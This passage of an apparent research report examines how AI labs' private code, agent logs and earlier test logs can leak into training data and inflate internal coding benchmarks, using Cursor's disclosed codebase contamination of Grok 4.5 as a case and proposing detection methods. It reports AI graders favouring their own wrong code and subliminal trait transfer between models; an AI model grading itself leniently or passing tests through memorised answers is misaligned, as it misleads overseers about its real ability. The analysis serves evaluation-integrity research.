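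Google fine-tunes models on engineers' requests to its coding assistant, the assistant's answers, and whether the engineer accepted, rejected or rewrote each answer. A rewritten answer is particularly revealing because it can contain the correct solution right after a failed attempt.

All of this evidence concerns people working with an assistant. Kini and colleagues do not cover agent-generated data in their paper, so it is unclear whether Google also trains on full agent logs. Those logs could contain much more code, since an agent may read dozens of files for a single task.

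Meta has tried to collect an even broader record. According to an April 2026 Reuters story carried by BusinessWorld, Meta was installing software on US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional images of their screens. Meta wanted the data to train agents that can do office work. LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "our models need real examples of how people actually use" computers.

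If an engineer reviewed the data-loader fix under such a programme, an image of it could have ended up in the training data. Meta paused the project in June after employee data became visible across the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026). The reports do not establish whether any code from these recordings was used to train a model.

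### Reinforcement-learning tasks from merged pull requests

A lab can also turn a merged pull request into a task for reinforcement learning. *daVinci-Dev* describes most of the necessary steps for public code. For each task, its pipeline packages the repository at a given commit with the software needed to run it and the repository's real unit tests. An agent then attempts the task up to four times. *daVinci-Dev* used the logs of these attempts for mid-training and fine-tuning, but a lab could use the same tasks for reinforcement learning. Much of this work is automatic, and SWE-rebench, an earlier project whose method *daVinci-Dev* follows, produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 Python repositories. Labs plausibly do the same with internal pull requests, but this is unconfirmed.

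In this kind of training, the tests alone determine the reward, so the model can learn the solution even if the engineer's reference change never enters the data. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, and training reinforces any success. By the end of training, the model may solve the task reliably.

If a lab trains a model on a task from its own codebase and later tests it on the same task, a high score may show only that the training worked. This overlap could easily happen by accident, because recent code changes with clear descriptions and reliable tests are the best material for both training and evaluation.

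### Documents, chat and incident reports

Google's training data include technical documentation, design documents and an internal site where engineers answer each other's questions. Kini and colleagues also mention data on how engineers diagnose problems in live services. They do not list general staff chat or written incident reports among their sources, so it is plausible but not confirmed that these enter training data too.

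Like the chat message about the unsaved seed, these texts can reveal a solution without any code. A design document may do so before anyone has written the code, and an incident report would probably describe both the symptom and the cause. General knowledge made up only 5% of Google's sample mix, but a small share does little to reduce the risk when one sentence can reveal the answer to a test.

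### Published and copied code

Some internal code eventually becomes public. A lab may release a library it built for its own use, or an engineer may contribute a fix to a public project. Web crawlers can then collect the repaired code for pretraining, even if the lab excludes its internal repositories. The training data usually includes the repaired file without the bug report, but it may include both if the project publishes its full history.

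Copies inside the company create the same problem, because excluding the original repository doesn't remove them. Working with public code, Zhu and colleagues excluded the benchmark's repositories by name, but considered that insufficient because projects often copy or bundle each other's code.

### Logs of earlier test runs

Every test run creates another record of the task, in a log that may contain the prompt, the old code and the agent's attempt. If the agent passed, that attempt is a working solution. A lab that tested ten model versions four times each on 41 tasks would have 1,640 logs. If it stored them with its ordinary agent logs, it could later train on them by mistake.

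Removing only the successful attempts would not prevent contamination. *daVinci-Dev* used about 55,500 failed sessions in mid-training along with 18,500 successful ones, because failed sessions show how an agent responds to errors. A failed attempt in a test log may still identify the right file or most of the cause. If the log includes the grader's output, it may reveal what the hidden tests check.

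The risk that test logs end up in training data depends on how well a lab labels its logs. Google draws both fine-tuning examples and evaluation tasks from logs of its internal coding tools. It holds some examples back from training, but a lab can do this reliably only if it knows which logs came from tests.

### Why labs want these records

Public code mostly shows finished work. *daVinci-Dev* points out that a commit history shows which files changed, but not how the developer found them or what the developer read first. Private records can fill in some of these steps. They also cover large systems and unusual tools that rarely appear on the public web.

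SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) describes a market in private code, commit histories, review discussions and tickets for AI training. The founder of a failed cryptocurrency startup received about $25,000 for its codebase. Google won the bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' corporate data with a $10 million bid. That data included about 30 million lines of code and about 1.9 billion emails, so the price is weak evidence of what the code alone was worth.

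An AI lab already owns a record of this kind covering the work of AI researchers. That makes it especially useful for training models to do AI research and for testing whether they can.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists public web data, "public and private datasets" and synthetic data from other models as training data. The private datasets could be licensed collections, internal code or both. The list does not mention employees' sessions or logs of test runs. Synthetic data could also contain internal solutions if the model that generated it had trained on the lab's repository.

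OpenAI has used its phrase about information that its "researchers provide or generate" since at least its o3 and o4-mini models. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which scores the company's disclosures for those two models, gave it one point out of 20 on the training-data indicators, for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out. OpenAI did not disclose its main sources of usage data or of new human-written data. Its general statement and Anthropic's are compatible with all six routes, and with a policy of excluding internal code entirely.

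### Why the team that builds the test may not know

The published accounts contain little about how testing and training teams share information, but Google's data preparation suggests how a testing team could miss an overlap. Google's sample mix groups data by type of task, such as "issues and fixes", and draws examples from code review, editors, documentation and several other systems. A tester with only a list of these datasets would not know which pull requests they contain. Google also tries different mixes on smaller models before choosing the final mix, so an early list may not match what the finished model trained on.

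Later training stages add their own data. A fine-tuning team might know every example it added without knowing that the model had seen the same fix in mid-training. If the testers ask only whether the lab trained on its monorepo, the training team could correctly answer no, even if it had used review comments and editor logs from the same project. The training team also can't search for the tested fixes without knowing which ones they are, and the testers have good reason to keep that list secret.

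## The Cursor codebase in Grok 4.5's training data

In July 2026, Cursor disclosed that the training data for Grok 4.5, a model it trained jointly with Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, included a copy of Cursor's codebase. Cursor also draws on that codebase for CursorBench, its test of coding agents. In March, it had described CursorBench as free of contamination.

### Tasks from engineers' own sessions

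CursorBench tasks come from sessions in which Cursor's engineers asked a coding agent for help. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), Cursor finds them with Cursor Blame, a tool that traces committed code back to the request behind it. Each trace provides a real request and the resulting code, which can serve as the reference change.

The tasks are larger and vaguer than those in public tests. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes one of the company's coding models, gives a median of 181 changed lines per task, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. The median request has 390 characters, while the medians for public benchmarks range from 1,185 to 3,055. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, the Cursor engineer who maintains the test describes a task that consists of an error trace and the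 word "fix". In another task, the request names the wrong module as the cause, to test whether the model will challenge the user.

In one published example, a program tries a scoring job up to three times, and an engineer complains that it reports failure even though the second and third attempts succeeded. The agent gets the code and the production logs, which contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a bug in a build tool, which translates the code in a way that carries an error from an earlier attempt into later ones.

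Cursor published this explanation of the cause in its report, along with the core of the reference change for a second task. If both tasks are still in the test, newer models may have learned the answers from the web, but two tasks would barely change the total score unless the test is very small.

### The claim of March 2026

Cursor justified the test by saying that public benchmarks use public repositories, which often leak into training data, whereas its own tasks come from private sessions, "completely avoiding train-set contamination". Private tasks guard against contamination through web crawling. But Cursor made the claim in a report on Composer 2, a model it had trained itself, and for that model the claim was true only if Cursor had kept its own code and its engineers' sessions out of training.

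The scores don't show whether contamination raised the CursorBench result. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an openly available model, and training raised its CursorBench score from 36.0% to 61.3%. That gain of 25.3 percentage points was much larger than the 14.4 points on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, or the 8.6 points on SWE-bench Multilingual. Contamination could produce that pattern. But Cursor also trained the model with the same tools and software that CursorBench uses, on tasks meant to resemble its users' requests, so the model should have improved most on CursorBench even without contamination.

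### Measuring models on the private codebase

Cursor also used its monorepo to measure models during development. It joined the files in alphabetical order and calculated how well each model predicted the text:

total loss = −Σ log p(token | the text before it)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower total means better prediction. Of the three possible base models Cursor compared this way, DeepSeek V3.2 had a loss of 11.75 million, Kimi K2.5 13.81 million and GLM-5 14.11 million. In a second test built from the monorepo, models had to reconstruct a file after a long series of edits, and DeepSeek again made smaller errors than Kimi. Cursor chose Kimi anyway because of its general performance and its efficiency on Cursor's systems, so the choice probably gave Composer 2 little or no special advantage on Cursor's code.

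Cursor measured the loss on its internal codebase throughout continued pretraining, and the loss fell steadily. Cursor had a practical reason to care about loss, because in an experiment with a smaller Qwen model, versions with a lower loss before reinforcement learning reached higher rewards after a fixed number of training steps.

None of this shows that Cursor trained Composer 2 on the codebase, and the loss measurements are, if anything, mild evidence that Cursor was trying to keep the code out. Measuring the loss does not change the model, and a developer would normally keep the measured text out of training, because otherwise a low loss might reflect memorization instead of skill. Cursor called the monorepo an "uncontaminated source" for comparing the base models.

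The measurements show that the people training the model had the codebase in a form that a model could read, but they do not prove that the codebase was in the training data for this stage. Cursor describes that data only as a large mix dominated by code, and does not state that it excluded its own repositories. Cursor has also not explained whether the later accident began with that copy of the codebase.

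### The July disclosure

SpaceXAI and Cursor released Grok 4.5 on 8 July. In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor wrote that an "earlier snapshot" of its codebase had entered training by accident and that "the exact impact is unclear". It had removed the data for future models and was working on a larger update to CursorBench, so it left the benchmark off the launch chart.

Cursor did not withhold the scores for long. LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026), an archive of results from the public leaderboard, recorded them on 18 July. Cursor had marked them with an asterisk and added a note much like the footnote. Cursor's product page *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* also still named CursorBench in the caption of its results chart.

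The footnote omits the date of the snapshot, the training stage that used it and whether it included the version history. The date matters most, because it determines whether the model only became familiar with the codebase or also saw finished solutions to the tasks. The footnote's word "earlier" could mean earlier than the tasks or only earlier than the current code. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), a newsletter's review of the launch, claimed that the training set had "memorized the answers", which goes further than anything Cursor disclosed. The same review noted that SpaceXAI had published neither a model card nor a knowledge cutoff for Grok 4.5.

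Contamination may also have come from the trillions of tokens of Cursor data in Grok 4.5's training, which record sessions of developers and agents working on code. CursorBench tasks come from the same kind of sessions. If the data included sessions by Cursor's own engineers, some answers would have remained even after Cursor removed the snapshot. Cursor has not disclosed whether the data included such sessions.

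### Clues in Grok 4.5's scores

On CursorBench 3.2, the version in use at the time, Grok 4.5 scored 66.7% at its high effort setting, which lets the model reason longer than the lower settings do. That was 4.4 points above the best result for Claude Opus 4.8. On the public SWE-Bench Pro, Grok trailed Opus 4.8 by 4.5 points, according to Handy AI. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Grok led by 4.4 points, the same margin as on CursorBench. Grok's CursorBench score therefore looks inflated when compared with its SWE-Bench Pro result, but not when compared with its Terminal-Bench result.

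An agent that is familiar with the code should also find things faster. Grok used about 19,500 tokens per CursorBench task, while Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting used about 71,400, or 3.7 times as many. But Handy AI reports a larger ratio, 4.2, for SWE-Bench Pro. Grok generally used fewer tokens, so its low token use on CursorBench is not a sign that it knew Cursor's code, although the effort settings may differ between the two comparisons.

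When Claude Fable 5 did so well on CursorBench that the Cursor team became suspicious, they read records of its reasoning on the hardest tasks and concluded that it was actually solving them. Such records usually show whether a model looked up an answer, but not whether it remembered the answer from training. The Grok 4.5 announcement does not mention a similar check.

### Scores on the later versions

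Cursor has since released CursorBench 4.0 and 4.1, but it does not list Grok 4.5 in the 4.0 results or, as of 1 December, in the 4.1 results. A drop in the model's standing on the new tasks might have indicated roughly how much the snapshot had helped. The table shows Grok 4.5's scores alongside those of its successors and of models that Cursor tested on at least two versions of the benchmark.

| Model and effort setting | CursorBench 3.2 | CursorBench 4.0 | CursorBench 4.1 |
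|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 High | 66.7% | – | – |
| Grok 4.5 Medium | 65.4% | – | – |
| Grok 4.5 Low | 63.5% | – | – |
| Grok 4.6 High | 69.9% | 40.4% | 41.3% |
| Grok 4.6 Extra High | – | 41.4% | 44.3% |
| Grok 4.7 Extra High | – | 46.3% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 67.2% | 41.7% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 Max | 70.0% | 46.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 Max | 61.5% | 34.1% | – |
| Composer 2.5 | 56.1% | 27.7% | – |

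The nearest substitute is Grok 4.6, which came out in August. It was 2.7 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on version 3.2, 1.3 points behind on 4.0, and 0.4 points ahead on 4.1. Grok 4.6's 3.2 score comes from SpaceXAI's launch table, as tbreak (2026) and LLMReference report, and all the other scores come from Cursor's leaderboard.

Grok 4.6 lost 29.5 points between versions 3.2 and 4.0, slightly more than any of the other 26 combinations of model and effort setting that appear on both leaderboards, which lost between 21.0 and 28.9 points. But it kept 58% of its earlier score, more than Sonnet 5 (55%) or Composer 2.5 (49%) and less than Opus 5 (67%), so the size of the drop doesn't by itself show that Grok 4.6 lost an advantage.

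It is also unclear whether Grok 4.6 had an advantage from the snapshot to lose. Cursor had promised to remove the snapshot for future models, but *Introducing Grok 4.6* says that the model "builds on Grok 4.5" and that Cursor used Grok 4.5 to regenerate the fine-tuning examples. If the two models share an earlier training stage that included the snapshot, Grok 4.6 may have kept some of what Grok 4.5 learned from it. Cursor and SpaceXAI used a new, larger base model for Grok 4.7, which makes it less likely to have kept anything from the snapshot but also makes it a poor stand-in for Grok 4.5.

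Comparing the two models on the old tasks is no more conclusive. Grok 4.6 beat Grok 4.5 by 3.2 points on CursorBench 3.2 and by about 12 points on DeepSWE 1.1, another coding test. The smaller gain on CursorBench could mean that the snapshot inflated only Grok 4.5's score. But models may also have had little room to improve on CursorBench. The best score Cursor listed for version 3.2 in July was 70.5%, and some of the remaining tasks may have been very hard or faulty.

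### Why new task types hide the effect

Even if Cursor had tested Grok 4.5 on version 4.0, the change in its ranking would not have measured the contamination, because the tasks also changed. Version 3.0 contained edits, refactoring and bug fixes. Cursor then added planning, code review, instruction following and other work, and version 4.0 introduced long tasks that include investigations and managing running jobs. A model might fall behind on these because it no longer benefited from the snapshot or because it was worse at long tasks.

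The other models' results show how much the tasks alone can affect scores. At medium effort, Opus 5 lost 21.0 points between versions 3.2 and 4.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost 28.9. Cursor has not reported that either model trained on its codebase, so the gap of almost eight points probably reflects differences in how well they handle the new tasks. Variation of that size could easily hide a five-point advantage for Grok 4.5.

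Smaller revisions also change scores. For version 4.1, Cursor modified the instruction-following tasks and gave agents more time. Among the models on both lists, score changes ranged from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 3.6, some of which will be random variation between runs. According to LLMReference, Cursor also attributed part of Claude Fable 5.2's score on version 4.0 to improved prompts and tooling.

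To measure the effect, Cursor would have to compare Grok 4.5 with an otherwise identical model trained without the snapshot. Without that comparison, it could still report results separately for tasks older and newer than the snapshot, provided the two groups contained similar kinds of work.

### Which developers hold the code

Private code is unseen only by models whose developers don't have it. Cursor's March 2026 claim was probably close to true for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cursor has to send those models parts of its code to test them, which creates a risk only if the companies keep the requests and train on them.

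Cursor helps train both Composer and Grok, so the leaderboard ranks models whose developers could have trained on the code alongside models whose developers probably could not. According to tbreak, SpaceXAI completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August, so the company behind Grok now also owns the codebase. By contrast, all published scores on OpenAI's Monorepo-Bench are for models from OpenAI, which owns the repository.

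## Code that earlier models helped to write

Cursor takes its test tasks from sessions in which an agent helped an engineer, so an AI model probably wrote at least part of many of the reference changes. AI labs' own repositories now also contain a lot of AI-written code. A new model may therefore be tested on a task whose reference change came from its predecessor, which can affect its score even if the lab keeps the repository out of training.

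### How much of the labs' code AI writes

Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into production in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because it cannot trace all of Claude's code and because automatic generators, not people, produced some of the other lines.

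OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in spring 2026 that AI was writing roughly 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). He did not specify a unit and added that it was hard to know what share AI was not writing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that in mid-August the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, but it does not give the share of code written by AI.

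Other figures describe only some teams or people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90% of the company's code, but added that this was true of many teams, not all. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the company-wide share of AI-written lines in merged code was closer to 50% at the time. The "100%" in Nolan (2026), *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, refers to the personal output of engineers such as Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code.

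The share of lines written by AI can differ greatly from the share of test tasks with an AI-written solution. If an agent merges one change of 2,000 lines and engineers merge nine changes of 50 lines each, AI has written 82% of the lines but 10% of the changes. A lab that draws its test tasks from those ten changes needs the 10% figure.

### Agent logs that contain the solution

Suppose an older model wrote the data-loader fix on 10 March, with an engineer supervising. The log of that session would contain the bug report, the old file, the new lines and probably an explanation of the cause. If the lab excludes its repository from training but includes its agent logs, it still trains the next model on nearly the whole test item. Such a log exists for every fix an agent writes, unless someone deletes it, but not for fixes that people write without help.

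Anthropic lists "data generated internally at Anthropic" among the training data for Claude Opus 4.5. This could include agent logs, but the phrase could cover many other things.

Agent logs contain both the task and its solution, so the experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that training on them would raise scores, but those experiments did not use agent logs. A lab could measure the effect by choosing 100 of 200 agent-written changes at random, then training one copy of a small model with the logs of those 100 and another without them.

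### Inherited style

Even if a successor was never trained on the log, it may assign a higher probability to the reference change than to other correct solutions because it learned from its predecessor's other work or from the same data as its predecessor. This can help it pass hidden tests that require particular details. It can also cause false positives in contamination checks that treat high probability as a sign of exposure.

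Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with versions that AI models had written from the same descriptions. They trained a simple statistical model on each author's code and measured how well it predicted code by the others. They expressed the result as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model faces at each token:

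perplexity = 2^H, where H = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(token | the five tokens before it)

In Python, models trained on AI-written code had a perplexity of 88 to 89 on human code. The model trained on code from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of 30.61 on code from DeepSeek-Coder, lower than its 38.25 on other code from GPT-3.5.

The last comparison shows why a high probability is poor evidence of inheritance. DeepSeek's code was easier to predict than GPT-3.5's own code because it was more repetitive. Models trained on human code also predicted AI-written code relatively well. Some of the difference came from names, but AI-written code remained more predictable when the researchers replaced all names with placeholders. The researchers used old coding models and simple word-sequence statistics, so their results may not apply to the probabilities that a current model assigns to its predecessor's code.

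More direct evidence that style persists between versions comes from prose. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on texts by the oldest of four versions in each of five model families, including GPT and Claude. It identified the right family for 99.7% of new texts by those versions and 84.3% of texts by later versions. Chance would be 20%. A family's style therefore changes over time but remains recognisable. The researchers also tested the classifier on models that had been trained on the outputs of another model, their "teacher". It identified the teacher of every such model, even when models with the same teacher had started from different base models. This suggests that training on a predecessor's outputs can pass on its style.

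Code from related models can still be told apart. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports up to 97.56% accuracy in distinguishing C programs written by two models of the same family. It is therefore more surprising when a model's code matches its predecessor's almost exactly than when it generally resembles it.

To measure inheritance in its own code, a lab could compare the successor with an unrelated model:

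excess = (A_successor − H_successor) − (A_unrelated − H_unrelated)

A is the average log-probability per character that a model gives to the predecessor's changes, and H is the same average for human-written changes. Suppose the successor scores −0.20 on the predecessor's code and −0.35 on human code, while an unrelated model scores −0.25 and −0.34. The gap, A − H, is 0.15 for the successor and 0.09 for the unrelated model. Subtracting the second gap from the first leaves an excess of 0.06 and removes the part that comes from AI-written code being more predictable for every model. The lab should use only changes that are newer than the successor's training data, since otherwise the excess could also come from the successor having trained on them.

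### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even if a lab removes every log that mentions the data loader, the predecessor's remaining logs might still pass on some of its traits. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's trait from outputs that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced the effect with code as the training data. The student acquired the teacher's preference for cats even though the researchers had filtered out the word "cat" and subtler references.

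Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that skills can pass this way too. They trained a teacher model to count letters, collected its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, and trained a copy of the original model on those answers. This student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%. When they trained only the attention layers of both models, the student reached 59.8%.

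Knowledge the student could not already have had was much harder to pass on. Dubiński and colleagues taught another teacher to predict the outputs of a random mathematical function. The student's predictions explained none of the variation in those outputs when it trained on the teacher's ordinary text, and 38% when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step. A specific bug fix lies between letter counting and a random function, because a capable model can work out much of the fix but not every arbitrary detail.

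The effect may also depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that it comes from LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, note that the effect vanished in that work when all the weights were trained. In their own LoRA experiments, a preference for owls appeared in 55.6% of answers after one generation of students and in 21.1% after ten. Unless a lab trains successors on their predecessors' probabilities, it has little reason to fear that they will learn a particular fix from unrelated logs. They might pick up general debugging skill from those logs, but that would be a real improvement in ability.

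### Graders that favour code like their own

Labs use models as well as hidden unit tests to grade work, particularly work that tests cannot score. Unlike the tests, a model grader could favour a familiar style. OpenAI used an agent to classify whether other agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, and Anthropic used Claude to judge Claude's coding sessions.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates justified from unjustified self-preference. The researchers asked 11 models to choose between their own answer and another model's, without saying which model wrote which, and showed each pair in both orders. For the coding tasks, they ran the programs to find out which answers were correct. The larger models mostly preferred their own code because it was better. But when their code was wrong and the other model's was right, they still chose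 their own in about 50% to 75% of cases.

That failure can occur even without a preference for familiar style, because a judge that misunderstood the problem when answering it may misunderstand it again when grading. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes a related criticism of early studies, in which a strong model could look biased simply because it preferred its own answers when they were better. A shared misunderstanding is still a serious problem for a test built from AI-written code. If the predecessor misdiagnosed a bug, the successor may repeat the diagnosis, and a grader from the same family may accept it.

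How accurately a model grades code also depends on where the code appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench tasks and rate them for correctness. When the patch was shown in a fresh conversation, the models rated a patch that passed the tests above one that failed in 99% of pairs. This fell to 92% when the patch appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in the same reply. Merely telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect. A lab can therefore avoid much of this bias by grading every attempt in a new conversation.

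Anthropic's check on one of its own graders is harder to interpret. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction, asked Claude models to propose a better next step, and had another Claude model compare each proposal with the researcher's choice. The best model in April 2026 won 64% of the comparisons. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models won only about 20%. The grader therefore doesn't always prefer Claude's proposals, but a slight bias toward them in both sets could have produced the same pattern.

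A lab could test its grader on programs that unit tests have already scored. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compares the number of programs a judge accepts with the number that pass their tests, separately for each model that wrote them. If a grader accepts too many programs from related models but not from other models, it is probably biased. The lab should also check individual verdicts, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out in the totals.

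### The work left to people

Engineers divide work between themselves and agents selectively. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and high-level planning still makes up very little of what its agents write. Human-written changes should therefore become harder for models over time, while every AI-written change is one that some model has already managed, perhaps with help.

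A change in the mix of tasks on a test can change a model's score without any change in its ability. Suppose a model passes 80% of the kinds of tasks that people usually give to agents and 30% of the kinds they usually do themselves. On a test with equal numbers of each, it scores 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55%. If the lab later rebuilds the test from newer code changes, and agents wrote nine in ten of them, the same model scores 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75%.

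However, AI models do more than take over the easy part of what people used to do. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that together reduced one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The supervising engineer estimated that this work would have taken a person four years, and without Claude, people might have left many of the bugs alone. If a lab sampled its test tasks at random from that month's changes, a large share might come from this one clean-up, and a model that had seen a few of the fixes might find the others easier.

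A higher pass rate on AI-written changes is therefore weak evidence of contamination. A lab could measure how much of the gap in pass rates comes from task difficulty by giving both kinds of task to another company's model that has had no access to the code. It could also have agents attempt a random sample of the tasks that engineers would normally keep for themselves, and record the results before anyone else starts work on them.

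### When a successor rewrites its predecessor's fix

Now suppose the lab kept the data-loader fix, its log and every discussion of it out of training, but the successor still writes the fix almost word for word as its predecessor did. If the exclusion worked, the successor never saw the solution, so it solved the problem through its own ability. Two models with similar training can produce the same code independently.

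The solution can also reach the successor indirectly. The lab might have trained an updated version of the predecessor on the merged fix, then used that version to write practice problems for the successor. If one of these problems was about a loader that loses its place after a restart, the successor has seen a near-duplicate, even though no person or program copied the original code. When a lab reports that a model never saw the fix, in practice this means only that the lab searched the training data and found nothing.

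Similar wording cannot settle the matter, but several comparisons can help.

| Comparison | Expected if the successor worked it out | Expected if it remembered the fix |
|---|---|---|
| The original predecessor attempts the task again many times | It often writes nearly the same code | Its attempts vary, but the successor repeats the merged version |
| Details that a human reviewer added to the predecessor's draft | Mostly absent, unless the task requires them | Often present |
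| A second successor, trained without the suspect data | It writes the same code about as often | It does so much less often |

The reviewer's additions are especially useful as evidence because they don't come from the predecessor's style. For example, the predecessor might have called the saved value "loader_state" and a reviewer might have renamed it "resume_cursor". A successor that writes "loader_state" may just share its predecessor's habits. If it repeatedly writes "resume_cursor", and that name appears nowhere else in the old code, it was probably trained on the merged version.

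For the first comparison, the lab must use the model that wrote the fix rather than an update that may have trained on it. If 30 of that model's 100 new attempts closely match the original fix, a similar rate from the successor is unremarkable. If only one attempt matches closely but 35 of the successor's do, the lab should search the training data again. The successor might also match more often because a better model settles on one good solution more consistently, so a comparison with the second successor is a stronger test, but training that model is expensive.

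Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, developed a method that a lab could adapt to examine individual lines of code. They took answers from a student model trained on a teacher's reasoning, and calculated how probable each sentence was under the teacher, the student before that training and the student afterwards. A sentence that was much more probable under the teacher than under the original student had probably come from the teacher. A lab could treat the predecessor as the teacher and look for lines that were improbable under both the predecessor and an early version of the successor, but very probable under the finished successor. Such lines would be worth investigating but would not prove recall, because ordinary training can also make a line more probable, and Liu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and science problems.

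### Recording who wrote the code

All of these comparisons require the lab to know which model wrote a change. The simplest record is a label in the commit message that names the agent. Amplifying (2026), a site that tracks the use of coding tools, counts 4.2 million pull requests opened by agents but warns that teams can remove the marks that identify an agent's work. A label also covers a whole commit, even if the agent wrote only three of its lines.

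Linking each block of code to the session that produced it is more precise. Cursor Blame, which Cursor uses to find test tasks, makes such links. The links let a lab find which log to exclude and which model version to rerun. They can break when an engineer pastes code from a chat window, moves it to another file or combines several commits into one. Anthropic acknowledges that its own attribution system has gaps.

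When no record shows whether a person or a model wrote a piece of code, researchers sometimes infer it from the code itself. Improta and colleagues avoided this by generating the AI-written versions themselves. They note that an earlier study of public repositories had relied on rules and a model's classifications. Inferred labels would make a study of inherited style circular, because the classifier would select code that looked like a model's and the lab would then find that it resembled a model's code.

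Even with complete records, code that both people and models edited is hard to classify. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which OpenAI's agents succeeded between January and July 2026 involved at least one human intervention. In the data-loader case, an engineer might work out that the loader loses its position and ask an agent to save it. The agent writes 40 lines, the engineer rewrites five, and a second agent reformats the file. By lines, the fix is almost entirely AI-written, but the engineer did the hard part, which was finding the cause. A lab could record separately who found the cause and who wrote the code, and leave mixed cases out of its comparisons between human and AI work. Leaving them out would remove many of the longer tasks, which are the most informative about research ability.

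To keep the answer out of training, the lab needs a list of every session that opened or discussed the changed code, including sessions whose drafts nobody merged. It does not have to decide who wrote the code.

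## Choosing tasks dated after the training data ends

A model cannot have trained on a fix that is newer than its training data, so a lab can be sure of this without finding every log or message that contains the fix. A time split keeps only the test tasks whose solutions first appeared after all the model's training data ended. The dates are hard to get right because a model usually has several training cutoffs, and a fix leaves traces in logs and messages before anyone merges it.

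### The procedure

The lab needs three steps:

1. List every stage of the model's training and the latest date of the data in each one. The list should include any earlier model whose weights the lab started from. If another model generated some of the data, the relevant date is the day it did so.
2. Find each task's first-appearance date, the earliest date on which any text revealing the solution existed.
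3. Keep the task only if that date is later than every cutoff on the list.

In symbols, the lab keeps a task with first-appearance date f if

f > max(c₁, c₂, …, cₖ),

where c₁ to cₖ are the cutoffs of the k stages.

In the hypothetical data-loader case, an engineer drafted the fix on 10 March and the team merged it on 20 March. The table compares both dates with the model's three cutoffs.

| Training data | Cutoff | Is the merge later? | Is the first draft later? |
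|---|---|---|---|
| Web data | 31 January | Yes | Yes |
| Repository snapshot | 15 March | Yes | No |
| Agent logs | 30 April | No | No |

The lab has to drop this task because the agent logs run until 30 April and may contain the repaired code. If the lab compared the merge date only with the snapshot date, it would keep the task, since the merge came five days after the snapshot. For this model, the lab can use only tasks whose solutions first appeared on or after 1 May.

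The rule is sometimes stricter than necessary. If the snapshot contained only the main branch, the draft of 10 March was not in it. A lab could then compare each source's cutoff with the date the solution reached that source. This keeps some tasks that the rule would exclude, but the lab has to know exactly what each source contained. The time split is attractive mainly because it requires little such knowledge.

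### Finding the first-appearance date

The merge date is the easiest to find, but it is usually the wrong one to use. Many teams combine a branch's commits into one new commit when they merge it. The main branch's history then shows only the merge date for the data-loader fix, 20 March, and the lab has to look in the pull request or the original branch to find the earlier date, 10 March.

The lab should also search tickets, design documents, chat and agent logs. It can search for the names of the changed files and functions and the wording of the error message, then have a person or a model read the matches. A reply suggesting that the loader should save its position counts as an appearance of the fix, but a ticket that reports only repeated examples does not, because it describes only the symptom. Agent logs are especially important to check because an agent may suggest a fix in passing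 weeks before an engineer takes it up. No such search will be complete, so a cautious lab might also require a few weeks between the last cutoff and the first appearance it found.

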